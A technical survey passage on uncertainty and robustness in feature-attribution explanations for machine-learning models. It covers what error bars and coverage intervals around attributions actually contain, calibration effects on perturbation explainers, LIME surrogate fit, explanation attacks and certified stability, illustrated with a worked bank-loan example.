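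A ReLU has no single slope at zero, so the forecast at the kink depends on an arbitrary choice of slope in the software. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) allows either 0 or 1. If the software uses 1, the gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 2). Increasing either feature slightly leaves the gradient unchanged, so the forecast variance is zero. If the software uses 0, the gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 0), and increasing either feature by 0.001 changes it to (1, 2). The estimated derivatives of the gradient's two components with respect to each feature are then 1,000 and 2,000, and the forecast variance is 10,000,000σ². With σ = 0.1, this is 100,000, while the true variance is 1.25.

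### What a plateau implies

If an explanation is continuous at an input, inputs close enough to it have nearly the same explanation. As the noise shrinks, almost every sampled input falls that close, so the variance of the explanation shrinks to zero, provided that the explanation stays bounded and the explainer itself isn't random. Under these conditions, if the variance levels off above zero as the noise vanishes, the explanation is discontinuous at that input.

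Chiaburu and colleagues instead suggest that ReLU limits how sensitive explanations are to noise, causing saturation. But an explanation that varies as much under noise of 0.000001 as under much larger noise is extremely sensitive to tiny changes. Some of their evidence is consistent with a jump. When they removed ReLU from the digit classifier, the plateaus disappeared. Gradient times input and integrated gradients then agreed with the formula, while gradient maps and guided backpropagation had zero variance. A network without kinks would behave this way if the rest of it were linear. They also left some forecast lines out of their plots because the slopes were too steep, and a small change that crosses a jump would produce such slopes.

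This inference is not conclusive, because the smallest noise was 0.000001, and a continuous change over an even shorter distance would also look like a jump in the plots. Rounding may also have affected the results. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) varied the slope that software assigns to a ReLU at exactly zero, which in theory should have a negligible effect. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it changed the computed gradients considerably about half of the time, which shows that networks do land on kinks in practice.

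It is also unclear which kinks would be responsible. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of exactly zero. If a unit has no constant term and all its inputs are black pixels, its total input is exactly zero, which is where its kink is. Such units could explain the plateau for gradient maps, but gradient times input multiplies the gradient at those pixels by values close to zero, which would hide the jump.

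The results for integrated gradients are even harder to explain. In the two-feature example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) touches the kink only at its end, so the average gradient along it barely changes under small noise. The variance is about 1.7σ², with no plateau. For the digits to show a plateau, either a sizeable part of the line would have to run along kinks, or the result would have to be affected by the software approximating the average with a limited number of steps.

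Measuring how far the digits with plateaus are from the nearest kink would directly test whether kinks cause the plateaus. Lee and colleagues proved that the distance from an input to the nearest kink is the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all hidden units, where z is the number that enters the unit's ReLU and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input. The formula gives 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0). If the digits with plateaus had distances well above 0.000001, kinks could not be the cause.

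Averaging can remove a jump. *SmoothGrad*, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a remedy for noisy gradients, repeatedly adds random noise to the input and averages the resulting gradients. At (1, 0) the average is (0.5, 1). With averaging noise of 0.1, the average changes smoothly as the input crosses the kink, and input noise of 0.01 produces a total variance of only 0.008. However, averaging only 50 gradients adds explainer variability of 1.25/50 = 0.025, which is larger than that 0.008, so the full benefit requires several hundred gradients. The average is also not the slope of f at any input, so the explanation becomes steadier partly because it describes a smoothed version of the model.

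### Zero variance is not reliability

The gradient at (1, 1) does not vary because the function is linear near that point. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) relies on the same property in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Their gradient depends on which units are on, so it stays constant until a unit switches on or off. The zero variance of the gradient maps on the car data is therefore probably correct and need not mean that the explainer failed to propagate uncertainty, but readers could easily mistake it for a sign of quality.

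At the input (0, 0), the example's gradient is (0, 0), and noise of 0.1 almost never changes it. This explanation is accurate about the slope at that point but misleading about larger changes, since raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. A reader who sees only the stable zero gradient might wrongly feel confident that neither feature matters.

The choice of what to vary matters just as much. The gradient map of the bank's linear model is (0.5, −1) for every applicant, so noise in the stated income gives it no variance, even though the weight of 0.5 is uncertain and a straight line may be the wrong model. An explainer that ignored the model and returned the same numbers for everybody would have zero variance under every kind of noise. Real explainers can come close to this. Chiaburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some widely used methods gave similar explanations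 for trained networks and for networks with random weights.

They suggest that users might confidently report uncertainty estimates when the formula and the simulation agree. JCGM also recommends running both when in doubt, and using the formula for similar problems if the results match. A match is good evidence that the variance is right for that input, noise source and noise level. For the gradient at (1, 1), the two methods match almost perfectly at σ = 0.1, with a variance of zero. At σ = 0.5, about 3.7% of draws cross the kink and the total variance is 0.18, but the formula still gives zero. A Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the explanation can change anywhere in a region, would have ruled out such an unexpected increase in variance, but this gradient has no finite one in any region that contains part of the kink.

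## What an interval around an explanation covers

Suppose the bank's letter gave income's contribution as a 90% interval instead of a single number. Such an interval should contain a particular value nine times out of ten, but the bank would have to say which value. There are at least four candidates, and an interval that contains one of them 90% of the time may not do so for the others.

### Four possible targets

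Suppose the bank's software explains a grade by comparing the applicant with 400 borrowers drawn at random from a large stored file on each run. The attribution to income is the income weight of 0.5 times the applicant's income minus the borrowers' average income. Incomes have a standard deviation of 15, so the attribution varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 15/√400 = 0.375. However, the file holds only recent borrowers, who earn 43 on average, while the average applicant earns 40. The runs therefore centre on 0.5 × (24 − 43) = −9.5, and 90% of them fall between −10.1 and −8.9.

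| What the interval should contain | Value in the example | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same pipeline | Between −10.1 and −8.9 in 90% of runs | None |
| The explainer's exact value on this model | −8.0 | Borrowers in the file earn more than the average applicant |
| The explanation of the best possible model | −7.2 | With unlimited data, the income weight would be 0.45 |
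| The true influence in the world | −4.8 | Income partly stands in for job security, and an extra thousand euros would itself raise the grade by only 0.3 |

The interval contains the result of another run nine times out of ten, but it misses the other three values. Drawing more borrowers per run would narrow it but leave it centred on −9.5. To correct the misses, the bank would need a better comparison file for the exact value, more training data for the best model, and something like an experiment for the influence in the world.

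Published intervals also differ in what they are meant to cover. BayesLIME's intervals are meant to cover the exact value the explainer would give for one model. Intervals from refitting are meant to cover the average explanation across the models that the learning process produces, which may differ from the best model's explanation.

### A band that covers the next run

Chen and colleagues prove a coverage result for another run. Take one point of an attribution map and sort S draws of its relevance from lowest to highest. Assume that these draws and one new draw are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new value is then equally likely to land in any of S + 1 places: below the lowest draw, between two neighbours, or above the highest. If there are no ties,

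Pr(k-th lowest ≤ new value ≤ ℓ-th lowest) = (ℓ − k) / (S + 1).

With 19 draws, the range from the lowest to the highest contains the next draw with probability 18/20, or 90%. This holds for any explainer and any network, even if the draws aren't normally distributed.

To test such bands, Chen and colleagues computed 40 maps per recording with dropout, built a band from 20 of them and measured how often values from the other 20 fell inside, which they call self-coverage. The nominal 90% band covered 82.1% of the held-out values. It fell short because the 5% and 95% quantiles were estimated from only 20 draws. Under the usual rule for computing quantiles, these lie close to the second-lowest and second-highest draws, and the expected coverage between those two draws is 17/21, or 81%. For a more exact reference, the researchers split the 40 draws at random 100 times and averaged the coverage.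 This also gave 82.1%, so the band performed as its construction implies, although readers would expect more coverage from a band labelled 90%.

For the Laplace approximation, the nominal 90% band covered 81.7%, against a reference of 83.1%. For the ensemble of five networks, each network was held out in turn, and the range of the other four had a coverage of 60.1%, against a reference of 60%.

Apart from ties, the ensemble's coverage had to be 60% whatever the networks had computed, because among any five different numbers, exactly three lie between the lowest and the highest of the other four. The dropout result was almost as predictable because its reference came from reshuffling the same draws. Self-coverage can reveal a programming error or draws that are not exchangeable, but passing the test is weak evidence of anything else.

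In particular, it is not evidence that the explanation is correct. If every dropout run highlighted the same wrong part of a recording, the held-out maps would fall inside the band just as often. The study came close to this with impulsive transients, which are very short events. Their average occlusion map from dropout had an overlap of only 0.004 with the true location, though the occlusion window is wide for such an event. Chen and colleagues also point out that the test doesn't compare the bands with the true posterior explanation distribution.

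The band also applies to each point separately. If it covers 82% of new values, a new map with 640 points will lie outside it at about 115 points on average. A band that contains the whole map needs to be much wider.

### Covering the explanation of the best model

In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) construct intervals for the explanation of the best possible model, the one with the lowest expected error on new data. They offer three methods for doing this and assume that the class of models contains the true relationship.

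Their frequentist method needs no prior beliefs about the model. Let L(f) be a model's expected error on new data and Lₙ(f) its error on the n training records. For simple enough classes, learning theory supplies a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − α, the two errors differ by at most ε for every model in the class at once. If f* is the best model and f̂ is the model with the lowest training error, then

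Lₙ(f*) ≤ L(f*) + ε ≤ L(f̂) + ε ≤ Lₙ(f̂) + 2ε.

The outer steps use the bound on the difference, and the middle step holds because no model has a lower expected error than f*. The best model therefore belongs to the Rashomon set with a tolerance of 2ε, and its explanation lies between the lowest and highest explanations in that set. This tolerance follows from the amount of data, unlike the bank's arbitrary 1%. However, finding the most extreme explanations is a hard optimisation problem. An approximate search can miss the true extremes but can't go beyond them, so any error makes the interval too narrow.

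Their Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over models, draws models from the exact posterior, explains each one and takes quantiles of the results. By the same counting argument as for the band from Chen and colleagues, the resulting interval covers the next draw's explanation. If the prior is right, the true model is distributed like one more draw from the posterior, so the interval also covers the true model's explanation. Dropout and the Laplace approximation only approximate the posterior, so their bands don't have this guarantee.

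The third method is for cases when sampling from the exact posterior is impossible. It adapts conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on calibration cases with known answers, then makes the interval around each new prediction wide enough to have covered the desired share of those cases. The true explanation of a real dataset is unknown, so Marx and colleagues simulate calibration cases. They draw a model from the prior, use it to generate outcomes for the real inputs, train a new model on those outcomes, and measure the gap between the two models' explanations. After 100 repetitions, the 96th smallest gap is the half-width of a 95% interval.

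To test the methods, they drew 100 true linear models with three features, two of them correlated at 0.99, and generated 100 records from each. They then checked whether 95% intervals contained the true Shapley-based attributions.

| Method | Needs | Guarantee | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting on subsamples | Nothing further | None | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | A simple class that contains the true model | At least 95% of datasets, for any true model in the class | 100% | 3.93 |
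| Bayesian | The right prior and exact posterior draws | At least 95% probability, given the data | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | The right prior | At least 95% on average over the prior | 96.0% | 1.05 |

Refitting gave by far the narrowest intervals, and they missed about half of the time. The probable reason is that the fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights and so tends to divide the weight between two nearly identical features in every refit. The refits then agree with one another and share the same error. The frequentist intervals never missed, but they were about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones. (Coverage is the share of 300 attributions, so the difference between 95% and 96% means little.)

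The researchers then made the prior wrong by drawing the true models from a distribution centred on 1 instead of 0. Bayesian coverage fell to 75.1%, while conformal coverage rose to 98.7%. The conformal guarantee also assumes the right prior, so its high coverage here may not carry over to other errors in the prior.

Marx and colleagues warn that the result depends on the prior, which is especially hard to choose for a neural network because few people have beliefs about individual weights. On MNIST, the conformal intervals narrowed as the number of training images rose from 10 to 1,000, and were negligible at 10,000. On the Auto MPG data, the intervals showed that displacement, horsepower and weight matter, but on a protein dataset they were too uncertain to support a meaningful ranking. The researchers also caution that an explanation of the true statistical relationship is not generally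 causal. In the bank example, a perfect interval of this kind would contain −7.2 and could still exclude −4.8.

### Guarantees for predictions and for attributions

A conformal guarantee covers the quantity recorded in the calibration cases. The bank's files record past borrowers' grades, so the bank can calibrate an interval for an applicant's grade. It cannot use those files to calibrate an interval for the true influence of income, because they don't record that influence.

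The Calibrated Explanations method gives each feature weight an interval. According to *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), which develops a quicker version, the method's interval for a regression prediction covers the actual outcome. If grades scatter around the line by 20 points, a 90% interval for the refused applicant's grade runs from about 17 to 83. Nobody has compared the intervals around weights with correct weights, so we can't conclude that the interval around the income weight contains the correct weight 90% of the time. The interval around a weight may still usefully show how the prediction's uncertainty affects that weight.

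The same distinction applies when SHAP explains a conformal classifier, which outputs a set of possible classes instead of one. Johansson, Sönströd and Maalej (2025), in *Explaining Set-Valued Predictions*, use SHAP to attribute the score that decides whether each class enters the set to the input features. Conformal prediction controls the error rate of the sets but gives no coverage guarantee for the SHAP values.

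A guarantee for attributions is possible if the calibration data contain attributions. The bank could compute exact SHAP values for 1,000 past applicants and use them to calibrate a faster approximation. *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to explanations that require a lot of computation. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) uses conformal methods to estimate the quality of fast approximations of Shapley values. Such intervals cover the explainer's exact value on this model, so even a well-calibrated interval will cover the wrong value if the explainer uses a poor comparison group.

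*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) argues that the correct explanations needed for calibration may not be available, particularly for images, so it instead uses conformal prediction to let users control how faithful an explanation is. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) proves a coverage result for the Shapley values of whole modalities, such as all the image data or all the text, rather than single features.

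Some networks are built to explain their labels by also predicting concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024) constructs sets that contain the relevant concepts with a chosen probability, provided that the calibration images have concept labels and are exchangeable with the new image. This guarantee doesn't cover what the network relied on, because a network could predict every concept correctly and still base its label partly on something else.

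### Unreliable probabilities on altered inputs

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all query the model on inputs with some features hidden or replaced. A network trained on ordinary photographs has had few half-grey images to learn from, and the probabilities it gives for them may not match how often it is right.

Suppose a classifier is 99% sure that a photograph shows a bee. When occlusion covers the bee's body, the probability falls to 95%, so the body gets an attribution of 0.04. But if the classifier is right only 60% of the time when it is 95% sure about images covered this way, correcting the second probability to 60% would raise the attribution to 0.39. Occlusion returns 0.04 on every run, so an interval for the result of another run has zero width and excludes 0.39.

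Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse this problem. They define the predictive power v(S) of a set of features S as the reduction in a classifier's average loss when it sees those features instead of none. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, they prove that

v(S) = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

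The information term is the mutual information between the true class and the model's output computed from S alone, which measures how much that output reveals about the class. The calibration error measures how much the model's probabilities, also computed from S alone, differ from the observed frequencies. The baseline bias comes from the prediction with every feature hidden, so it is the same for every S and doesn't affect rankings.

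Under the theorem, miscalibration can reverse a ranking. If income carries 0.30 units of information and rent carries 0.20, income should rank first. But with calibration errors of 0.15 for income and 0.02 for rent, their scores before adding the baseline bias are 0.15 and 0.18, so rent ranks first. If the model is perfectly calibrated on all the altered inputs, the predictive power equals the information.

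For the explanation of a single prediction, their result is much weaker. Let φ be the actual attributions of d features, and φ* the attributions from a perfectly calibrated model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2 × largest calibration error + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

At 95% confidence, the square root in the bound is already about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them can't exceed 4. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at that confidence level, even when the calibration error is zero. Any claim that calibration improves individual explanations needs experimental evidence.

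Decker and colleagues' correction, ReCalX, extends a standard method called temperature scaling, which divides the network's class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If two classes have scores of 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 95% when T = 1 and 82% when T = 2. Ordinary temperature scaling learns one T from unaltered inputs. ReCalX sorts altered inputs into bins, usually ten, by the share of features hidden, and learns a separate T for each bin. For each bin, the researchers used ten altered copies of each of 200 validation examples.

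The table shows results for four image classifiers on ImageNet, with hidden pixels set to zero. Sensitivity is the reverse of robustness, so lower values are better. The sensitivity figures are for feature ablation, a form of occlusion that hides one feature at a time.

| Classifier | Largest calibration error: original | After temperature scaling | After ReCalX | Average sensitivity: original | After ReCalX |
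|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 0.965 | 0.825 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.716 | 0.602 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 | 1.041 | 0.880 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 1.140 | 0.922 |

Temperature scaling on unaltered images increased the largest error for ViT, so a model can become better calibrated on ordinary inputs but worse calibrated on the altered ones the explainer uses. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 6.9% to 92.3%. Average sensitivity also fell for LIME and KernelSHAP. Feature ablation does not sample randomly, so reduced sampling noise cannot explain its improvement.

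Lower sensitivity doesn't make an explanation more accurate, so the researchers also removed the features each version ranked highest, retrained the model without them, and measured the increase in its loss. On an electricity dataset, removing ReCalX's top three features increased the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original top three. In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), the same researchers compared Shapley explanations of 200 images with the regions people consider important. For DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240, which is still low. The share of positive importance inside the box around the object rose from 36.2% to 38.2%.

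Whether the original explanations were wrong depends on what they are meant to describe. The classifier in the bee example outputs 95% for the covered photograph, so 0.04 is faithful to the classifier. The corrected 0.39 better reflects how much the body reveals about the class. ReCalX never changes which class the model ranks first for a given input, and it preserves the information in the model's output for each set of visible features. But it changes the probabilities, so the new explanation describes the model together with its correction. If a bank sets interest rates from the uncorrected probabilities, an explanation of those rates should also use the uncorrected probabilities.

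### Surrogates that fit in the wrong place

LIME has another bias that repeated runs may not reveal. Its linear model, known as a surrogate, can fit well on average but badly near the case it is meant to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this with a small neural network that separated two crescent-shaped groups of points. He chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided. For each point, he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random variations of it and compared the surrogate with the network on 4,500 new ones.

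The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the chosen points. Only 4.3% of the variations fell that close, so the larger error hardly affected the average. At the points themselves, the surrogate's probability differed from the model's by 0.19 on average. Burger also computed a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant prediction. It was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the points.

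These points lay on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes quickly, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere. But a small change could reverse the loan decision for applicants near the boundary, and they may have the most use for an explanation.

Burger then tested whether the variations describe cases that could exist. He used five numerical features from census records, including capital gains and capital losses, neither of which can be negative. Adding independent normal noise produced impossible records in 72.9% of cases. Most people have zero gains and zero losses, so noise makes each figure negative half of the time and at least one negative 75% of the time. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help, with a rate of 73.2%. Drawing from the 150 nearest real records produced no impossible records. LIME's sampler, tested on a different set of features without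 gains or losses, broke physical limits in only 0.2% of cases, so the problem depends heavily on the features.

If an explanation is meant to describe how the bank treats real applicants, fitting it to the model's behaviour on impossible variations, such as negative incomes, can introduce a bias that more variations won't remove. Using impossible variations doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, though, and a researcher may want to probe a model with them.

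The choice of variations can also change an explanation without making it fit worse. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest with LIME's fitting procedure, first using nearby real records and then using the same records with their feature values shuffled. Depending on which features he shuffled, the top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he drew the real records again. The error on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Switching to LIME's own sampler changed the top feature in 90% of cases and raised the error to 0.0172, but that sampler differs in several ways at once.

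### When explainers disagree

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, argue that inconsistency between explanations is itself a form of uncertainty about which one is correct. For example, a loan officer who wants to know whether income or debt mattered more might get different answers from several respected explainers, with no obvious way to choose between them. Reporting one answer with a narrow interval would hide this disagreement. Bobek and Mozolewski describe work that either combines explainers in a weighted ensemble or adds a training penalty that encourages attribution methods to agree.

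The opposing view is that explainers measure different quantities, as Ancona and colleagues argued for gradient maps and gradient times input. The refused applicant's three scores for income, 0.5, +12 and −8, average 1.5, which is not an estimate of any of those quantities. An interval from −8 to +12 would have no meaningful coverage, because there is no single value for it to contain. Burger makes a similar point about surrogates: two sets of coefficients can describe different aspects of a curved model, and neither is necessarily wrong.

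This defence fails when the explainers are meant to estimate the same thing. KernelSHAP and the permutation estimator both approximate Shapley values, so if they use the same value function, any difference between them is error and belongs in the error bars. The rules that Bobek and Mozolewski study can also contradict each other. Their explainer produces an if–then rule for each case, such as "if income is below 30, refuse". Rules made for two neighbouring applicants may both apply to a third and give opposite decisions. The model gives the third applicant only one decision, so at least one rule gets that decision wrong, and querying the model would show which.

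Their method scores the overlap between contradictory rules among nearby cases and adds a condition to rules that are too general. The score fell by an average of 10.6% over 1,350 combinations of dataset and settings.

Even when every explainer is exact, the loan officer is still unsure which question to ask. More computation can't resolve this, but the bank can by deciding whether its letter should compare the applicant with the average applicant, someone who earns nothing, or the same person on a slightly higher income.

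Agreement between explainers is also limited evidence that they are right. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP can all hide features by substituting the same neutral value. If the model is overconfident whenever debt is hidden, all three may understate debt's importance. A weighted average of them would repeat the error, and their agreement would look like independent support for it.

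## What it means for an explanation to be robust

An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Robustness is easier to measure than whether an interval covers the right value, because it only requires comparing explanations with one another. Testing coverage requires knowing the right value, which is often impossible. Researchers measure the change in explanations in several ways, and the same explanation can be robust by one measure but not by another.

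### Average change, worst-case change and ranking

One version of the bank's grade rises by 0.5 points per thousand euros of income up to 30 thousand and then stays flat, while each thousand of debt still lowers it by 1 point. The gradient map is (0.5, −1) for an applicant who earns less than 30 thousand and (0, −1) for one who earns more. Suppose an applicant's income of 29 thousand can vary by up to 2 thousand either way, with every value equally likely.

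A quarter of the incomes between 27 and 31 thousand lie on the flat part, where the explanation differs by 0.5, so the average change is 0.125. The worst-case change is 0.5. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call this the max-sensitivity:

max-sensitivity = largest ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ for any x′ within a distance r of x.

The ranking doesn't change, because debt has the larger slope on both sides of the kink. In other cases the ranking changes while the attributions hardly move. If income scores 3.01 and rent 3.00, a shift of 0.02 is enough to put rent first. Researchers usually measure changes in ranking by the share of the top k features that stay in the top k, or by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

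*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends reporting the worst case alongside the average, since an acceptable average can hide one large change. In practice, the reported worst case is the largest change among a sample of inputs, so it can underestimate the true worst case but never overestimate it. Ten random incomes would all miss the flat part about 6% of the time. For an image with thousands of pixels, random sampling is even less likely to find the worst change.

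### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and take the largest ratio nearby:

L(x) = largest ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within a distance ε of x.

A larger L means a less robust explanation. For the applicant who earns 29 thousand, the nearest income with a different explanation is just above 30 thousand, so L = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. The table shows what happens closer to the kink.

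| Income (thousands) | Average change | Worst-case change | L | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 29.9 | 0.238 | 0.5 | 5 | None |
| 29.99 | 0.249 | 0.5 | 50 | None |

Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite as long as the attributions do, while the ratio can be unbounded for gradient maps of ReLU networks.

No value of L is good or bad in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it to compare explainers. But two explainers may differ in L partly because they measure different things. The gradient map and SHAP both explain the bank's original linear model correctly, but L is 0 for the gradient map and 1 for SHAP, because an extra thousand euros of debt changes debt's SHAP value by 1 point.

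They used an optimiser to search for the nearby input with the largest ratio. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, it found a nearly identical image whose gradient map looked very different, although the network's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Small changes to handwritten digits significantly affected every explainer they tried, LIME most of all.

Some of LIME's result may be sampling noise, which the ratio magnifies. For example, a difference of 0.02 between runs becomes a ratio of 2 when the inputs are 0.01 apart. However, the search may have missed the worst cases for LIME and SHAP, because it allowed them only 40 evaluations, compared with 200 for the other explainers.

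### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for the worst case with an attack that changes an image step by step to make its explanation as different as possible, while keeping the predicted class and limiting the change to each pixel. They tested it on 512 photographs and three explainers. After random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000, and the attacks changed the explanations far more. In one example, the network still recognised a truck, but the explanation now highlighted a cloud above it.

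The attack follows the slope of the explanation, which is zero almost everywhere for the gradient map of a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the attack on a smoothed copy of the network, and the resulting images also worked against the original network. So an explanation with zero variance under the linear formula can still be easy to attack.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new explanation. They made hardly visible changes to a photograph that turned its explanation into a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", while the network's output stayed about the same. They traced the problem to the network's geometry and derived an upper bound on how much an attacker can change the explanation.

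Attackers can also tamper with the model instead of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model discriminates on real data, but LIME and KernelSHAP produce harmless-looking explanations for it. Measuring robustness to small input changes might not reveal this tampering.

### Smoothing and certified stability

A failed attack doesn't prove that an explanation is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a guarantee that no input change up to a stated size can alter the explanation in a stated way.

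Smoothing makes such guarantees possible. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad has a finite Lipschitz constant. The bound on this constant grows with the model's largest gradient and shrinks as the noise increases. In the bank example, an exact average over noise with a standard deviation of 1 thousand euros limits L to about 0.2 for every applicant, and a standard deviation of 2 thousand euros limits it to 0.1.

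Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They add noise to an image many times and record whether each pixel is among the most important K% in each copy. If a pixel gets the same answer in more than a share τ of the copies, it keeps that answer for every input change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Pixels without a clear majority get no certificate. The method works for any explainer, but the guarantee covers the majority vote and not the original attribution map.

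With their main settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. R measures the length of the change over the whole image, which has 150,528 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over the image alters each number by about a fifteenth of one brightness level. Changes far smaller than the 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues used can therefore fall outside the certificate.

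Anani and colleagues compared 12 explainers on five image classifiers. When the explainers worked at the level of input pixels, the method certified the most pixels for RISE, which averages the model's outputs over random masks, and the second most for layer-wise relevance propagation. It certified almost none for gradient maps, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different property with a similar name, which is whether the features an explanation selects are enough to settle the prediction. They show the model only those features, then reveal a few more and check whether the prediction holds. In one example, the patches LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more changed the prediction to a coral reef. The explanation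 itself does not change in this test.

Jin and colleagues define "soft stability" as the share of all ways to add features to an explanation, up to a given number, that leave the prediction unchanged. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 random additions, whatever the model. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it. They also use this result to certify "hard stability", meaning that no addition changes the prediction, although the result still allows for rare exceptions.

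An earlier method guarantees hard stability, but only for a smoothed model, which averages predictions over copies of the input with features hidden at random. If smoothing keeps each feature a quarter of the time, the guarantee covers at most two added features, and the model becomes noticeably less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that milder smoothing often improved soft stability with little loss of accuracy.

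### Should the explanation stay fixed when the model changes its behaviour?

An extra thousand euros raises the grade by half a point at an income of 29 thousand but adds nothing at 31 thousand. A faithful gradient map has to differ between the two applicants, because the same slope would be wrong for at least one of them. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise attribute the fragility under their attacks to the network, because the gradient map correctly measures the network's slope both before and after the attack.

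Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how robust an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An explanation used to debug a model needs to show everything that influences the output, including erratic effects of background noise. But if the goal is to understand the phenomenon behind the data, the explanation needs to show which features matter consistently, so it may have to be more robust than the model.

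If the model is partly responsible for unstable explanations, one remedy is to change it. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees for SHAP, RISE and CXPlain that imply more robust explanations for models whose outputs change smoothly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tests adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to increase its error. The explanations became more stable under random input noise. But relative to the change in the network's output, they became less stable on all three image datasets, for both gradient maps and integrated gradients.

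These results are compatible because adversarial training can reduce changes in the output proportionally more than changes in the explanation. Suppose noise changes the explanation by 1 and the output by 2, a ratio of 0.5. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 0.8 and 1, the explanation is steadier, but the ratio rises to 0.8. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training reversed part of the rise in the ratio, but the ordinary network still had the best ratio in all six comparisons. It was also much more accurate on unaltered images. On one dataset, its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 70.8% for adversarial training alone and 66.6% for adversarial training with blurring.

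Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that a test of an explainer should only compare inputs that get similar outputs from the model. Let F(x) be the model's score for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability. They define x′ as similar to x if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ.

Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ over similar inputs, so lower values are better. Random noise is a poor way to find such inputs because it often changes the predicted class. In one example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the class in about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it in 85%. The researchers instead train a generative adversarial network for each image. One part generates images, and another is trained to distinguish them from copies of the original. Extra terms in the training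 objective keep the predicted class the same and control the difference in score. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

Kiourti and colleagues tested about eight common explainers on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, using one well-trained and one poorly trained network for each dataset. An existing sensitivity measure ranked the explainers differently on the two networks. For the colour photographs, integrated gradients came last on the well-trained network and fourth on the poorly trained one. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order on both networks for each dataset, so they conclude that it measures the explainer and not the quality of the model.

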